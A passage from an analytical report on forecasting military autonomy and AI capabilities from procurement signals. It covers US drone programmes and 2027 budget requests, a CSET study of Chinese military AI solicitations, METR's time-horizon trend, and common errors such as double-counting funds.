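| Replicator | Hicks's speech, August 2023 | Machines already existed | 22 (hundreds) |
| Small attack drones | First solicitation, December 2025 | 2 (first contest) | 9 (13,440) |
| Spoken orders for mixed drones | DIU's contest, January 2026 | No results published after 11 | None after 11 |

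The first demonstration took between two months and five years. Delivery in quantity took nine months in the fastest case and never happened in the slowest. Most of the difference comes from whether the machine already existed. When it did, as with Replicator and the small attack drones, the armed forces had hundreds or thousands within two years. When engineers had to develop it, the first demonstration outside a simulator took 29 to 60 months.

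An average of these figures would mislead. Only two cases reached delivery in quantity, after 22 and nine months, an average of about 16 months. The unfinished cases have already run for 11, 45 and 91 months, so a forecaster who uses 16 months assumes that the next programme will resemble the fast ones. The true spread is probably wider, because these cases are well documented and signals that led to nothing tend to leave fewer records.

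The measured time also depends on the starting date. The first demonstration of a self-driving military vehicle over rough ground took about 270 months instead of 60 if counted from 1983. Delivery of the attack drones took 13 months instead of nine if counted from July 2025, when Hegseth loosened the buying rules.

Senior officials can shorten the wait. Hicks and Sherman write that a Pentagon effort begun in 2022 to clear obstacles from selected programmes brought them into service two to four years sooner on average. They also credit the Pentagon's experimentation fund with speeding up a Marine Corps targeting system by five years. Hicks was in charge of both efforts, and the projects were already under way, so the figures are weak evidence of how fast a new idea could move.

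### A method in four steps

1. Place the signal on the commitment ladder, and use the number from the most binding rung that has one.
2. Apply the record of similar signals.
3. Ask whether the test or contract rewards the capability in question.
4. Check whether a commercial market would produce the capability anyway.

The first step matters because quantities usually shrink between public statements and actual orders. In November 2025, Army Secretary Daniel Driscoll said the Army would seek at least a million drones in two to three years. In October 2026, Hegseth spoke of "hundreds of thousands of one-way attack systems this year" (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*). The Drone Dominance Program planned for 200,000 or 340,000 drones by 2027 or early 2028, and its first order was for 22,320.

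For the second step, different kinds of signal seem to need very different discounts. The Pentagon has so far obligated about 1 percent of the ceilings on its AI model agreements and its counter-drone contracts. It ordered about three-quarters of the drones it had planned for the first Gauntlet, for which Congress had already approved the money. Of the first 23 projects tested through the experimentation fund, about 39 percent moved on to the armed services. With so few projects, the underlying rate could be from about 20 to 60 percent. Officials had also picked these projects for their promise, so projects from an ordinary solicitation probably move on less often.

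The first Gauntlet did not test jamming, so a forecaster who followed the third step would not have expected it to favour drones that finish an attack without their pilot.

The fourth step affects how much weight to give the signal. If the capability has a large civilian market, it will probably appear whatever the government does, and the signal mainly helps predict when soldiers will get it. If it has no civilian market, as with software that coordinates armed boats, cancelling the programme may mean that nobody builds it.

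### The method applied to the 2027 drone request

The Pentagon's 2027 request has $1 billion in the ordinary budget, and about $53.6 billion that depends on a further reconciliation bill. If *p* is the chance that Congress passes that bill with the drone money intact,

*expected funding = $1 billion + p × $53.6 billion.*

The probabilities in the table are only illustrative. The last column applies them to the $4.5 billion for collaborative autonomy, the part most likely to fund research.

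| Chance of the bill | Expected funding, all drone work | Expected from the bill for collaborative autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $6.4 billion | $0.45 billion |
| 30% | $17.1 billion | $1.35 billion |

The expected figure is useful for comparing this request with other programmes, but it is a poor basis for planning a factory, because this simple model assumes Congress provides either $1 billion or $54.6 billion. The most likely total is $1 billion with either probability.

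Congress might also pass a smaller bill. Under the House's $60 billion framework, the drone work's share would be about $9.2 billion. With a 10 percent chance of the full sum and a 30 percent chance of this smaller one, the expected total is $1 billion + $5.4 billion + $2.8 billion, or about $9.1 billion. The Pentagon might also find money elsewhere. Its chief technology officer, Emil Michael, said in June that without the bill "we just make other trade-offs" against expensive traditional weapons (Freedberg 2026, *Pentagon may 'sacrifice' traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*).

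The Pentagon would also have up to five years to commit the reconciliation funds, according to PureSource News. Spread evenly over that period, the $16.1 billion expected from the bill at a 30 percent chance comes to about $3.2 billion a year.

The record suggests a chance nearer 10 percent than 30, since Republicans will lose control of Congress in January. *Appropriators slash Trump's $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that in November even the Republican-led Senate appropriators argued that relying on reconciliation "threatens" the president's missile defence programme, which needs the same bill.

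Officials have published no test for the third step, but the Department of War describes what each part would pay for. Companies would develop interfaces, mission control and "intent-based tasking" (a commander states an aim and software works out the steps) while testing them on real machines, which favours firms that already have working software. When buying systems, the department would give priority to those that manufacturers can build and sustain with existing capacity, which favours current designs. Civilian firms already sell much of the logistics equipment in the request, but they have little reason to develop coordination software for weapons.

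Putting the four steps together, a forecaster in December 2026 could reasonably expect the following by the end of 2027:

- Soldiers will very likely receive tens of thousands more small attack drones, because Congress has already funded them.
- One operator will probably direct a mixed group of drones in an exercise, since firms have worked on this for Replicator since 2024 and for the DIU contest since January.
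- Thousands of larger coordinated machines are unlikely to be in regular use, because the money is doubtful and even Replicator, which bought existing designs, had delivered only hundreds after 22 months.

The second forecast could come true without any change in the third. If the full bill passed in December, all three would become more likely, but the third would gain the least because factories would have only a year to respond.

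### Reading the Chinese military's requests

A forecaster can also analyze a government's requests in bulk. For *China's Military AI Wish List*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024. They used keywords and a language model to pick these out of a larger set, translated them with a model, and then read a large subset themselves.

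The requests give a good idea of where the Chinese military wants effort to go. Many were for sensors to find American ships and submarines, or for ways to counter American satellites. Others were for software to help commanders make decisions, which Probasco and colleagues link to the military's doubts about its own officers. Some were very specific, such as one for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

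Most of the budgets were small, and bidders often had only three to six months to finish the work. Probasco and colleagues think many of the requests were trials, with low expectations for each. Judging by the lags in the cases above, three to six months is enough to adapt a product but not to invent one. ETO's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, which draws on the same line of research, supports this reading with a list of requests for DJI drones, Unitree robot dogs and iFlyTek algorithms, all already on sale.

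The evidence has serious limits. It contains no classified requests, and Probasco and colleagues did not count requests by task or technique because many documents were too vague or covered more than one. They could not tell whether any proposal led to a working system or to one the military adopted. Others would struggle to repeat the study because the documents are no longer online and the researchers withhold the references. They also left most robots and autonomous vehicles for later reports, so the study is a better guide to sensing and command software than to autonomy. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, which summarises the team's wider work, mentions trials of unmanned combat vehicles and drone swarms.

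Chinese officials seem to have published many requests to reach commercial firms that had never worked with the military. Award notices, which are more binding than requests, give a somewhat different picture. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, an earlier study of AI-related contract awards, found that 11 of the 15 most successful bidders were state-owned companies or research institutes with defence ties. A forecaster who relied on requests alone might overestimate how much work would go to newcomers.

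None of these studies tests whether requests predict capabilities. To test this, a researcher could use the requests from 2023 to list, before looking at the outcomes, which capabilities should be in use by the end of 2026. The researcher could then check the list against contract awards, military exercises and equipment on public display, such as the uncrewed aircraft and vehicles at China's parade in September 2025. The list would also have to be more accurate than the simpler forecast that the Chinese military will adopt whatever Chinese companies already sell. Otherwise, reading 9,000 documents would not have improved the forecast. Secrecy would still hide some capabilities, and a vehicle shown in a parade may not work.

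The Chinese police contracts are the closest thing so far to a test of whether demand signals predict capabilities. They predicted what firms later made, but they were signed contracts, and their effect on commercial software became clear only in the third year.

### General-purpose models and METR's trend

Forecasters can predict general-purpose AI abilities better from direct tests of models than from procurement records. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for the hardest software tasks that the model completes about half the time. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon doubles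 about every 3.6 months.

Extending the trend is simple arithmetic:

*future horizon = present horizon × 2^(months ahead ÷ doubling time).*

At a doubling time of 3.6 months, 27 hours becomes about 270 hours in a year, or nearly seven working weeks. At the slower rate in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which is a doubling about every seven months since 2019, it becomes about 90 hours, a third as long.

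Even people who follow AI progress closely can underestimate it. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a forecaster who now works at METR reviewed their predictions from 14 January 2026 for the rest of that year. About a month later, the ones for software engineering already seemed "much too conservative". Defence forecasts are usually too optimistic instead, because officials announce dates that suppliers then miss.

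METR's trend also covers only some abilities. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did much worse on tasks where success is hard to check. METR staff found none of the evaluations designed by AI models useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Autonomous weapons may likewise improve faster in contests than in judgement, because a computer can easily record whether a drone hit its target but not whether it should have attacked.

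For the frontier of general-purpose models, the trend is the better guide, and demand signals are more useful for predicting when armed forces will get to use them. The reconciliation request's $46 billion for government-owned AI computing, nearly as much as for drones, might be large enough to change this, but it is under 3 percent of worldwide AI spending in 2025 and depends on the same doubtful bill.

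### Signals that mislead

Secrecy hides the details a forecaster most needs. For Replicator, the Pentagon and Congress agreed to publish only a rough total, partly because naming the budget lines would have shown which kinds of drone the Pentagon was buying. China's open requests are partly meant to find new commercial suppliers, so the public record probably overrepresents commercial technology relative to what the established defence companies are building.

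Governments also make some announcements to impress a rival. Hicks did this with Replicator, and her team worked out the wording with intelligence experts. The Pentagon did buy the drones, but a government that wants to deter a rival has reason to announce an ambitious goal whether or not it expects to reach it.

Some invented numbers show how much to discount such an announcement. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a government will field thousands of a new machine within two years. A government with a real plan would announce it 90 percent of the time, and one without a plan would make the same announcement 45 percent of the time to worry its rival. After the announcement, the chance that the plan is real is

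*(0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.45) = 46 percent.*

Now suppose the legislature appropriates the money, which would happen 90 percent of the time with a real plan but only 10 percent without one. The same calculation gives a 79 percent chance that the plan is real. Appropriations are better evidence than speeches because they are harder to obtain without a real plan.

A request for a capability that already exists can look like a forecast of a new one. A deadline of a few months usually means the capability already exists.

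The most common error is probably counting the same money more than once. In October 2026 Hegseth asked for roughly $50 billion in reconciliation money for autonomous systems. Oliverio reported this as separate from the $53.6 billion, but warned that the budget documents leave unclear whether it is the same money. It very probably is, because the department's overview puts the whole $53.6 billion in the reconciliation request. ExecutiveGov also reports more than $74 billion for drones and counter-drone technology, and nearly $55 billion for DAWG. The four figures add up to about $232 billion, but if the largest includes the rest, as seems likely, the real request is less than a third of that.

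The name "Drone Dominance" adds to the confusion because it refers to both the contests, which Congress has funded, and the $53.6 billion request, which it has not funded.

Estimates for a single law can also differ widely. Hicks and Sherman estimate how much the 2025 reconciliation act gave to Replicator's kinds of systems, and they cite two other estimates of the act's funding. Senator Wicker counted $16 billion for speeding up innovation, including drones, cheap munitions and AI, and analysts at the Council on Foreign Relations counted at least $7.7 billion for large numbers of cheap, precise weapons. Each figure may be right for the category it covers, but a forecaster who added all three would count some drones three times.

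Budget labels can also make research spending look larger than it is. In the 2027 reconciliation request, the department lists $100.5 billion of defence-wide money under research, development, test and evaluation. At least $40.6 billion of that is for critical minerals and industrial capacity. An analyst looking for spending on autonomy research should check the individual budget lines, record the bill or law behind each sum, and count each line once.
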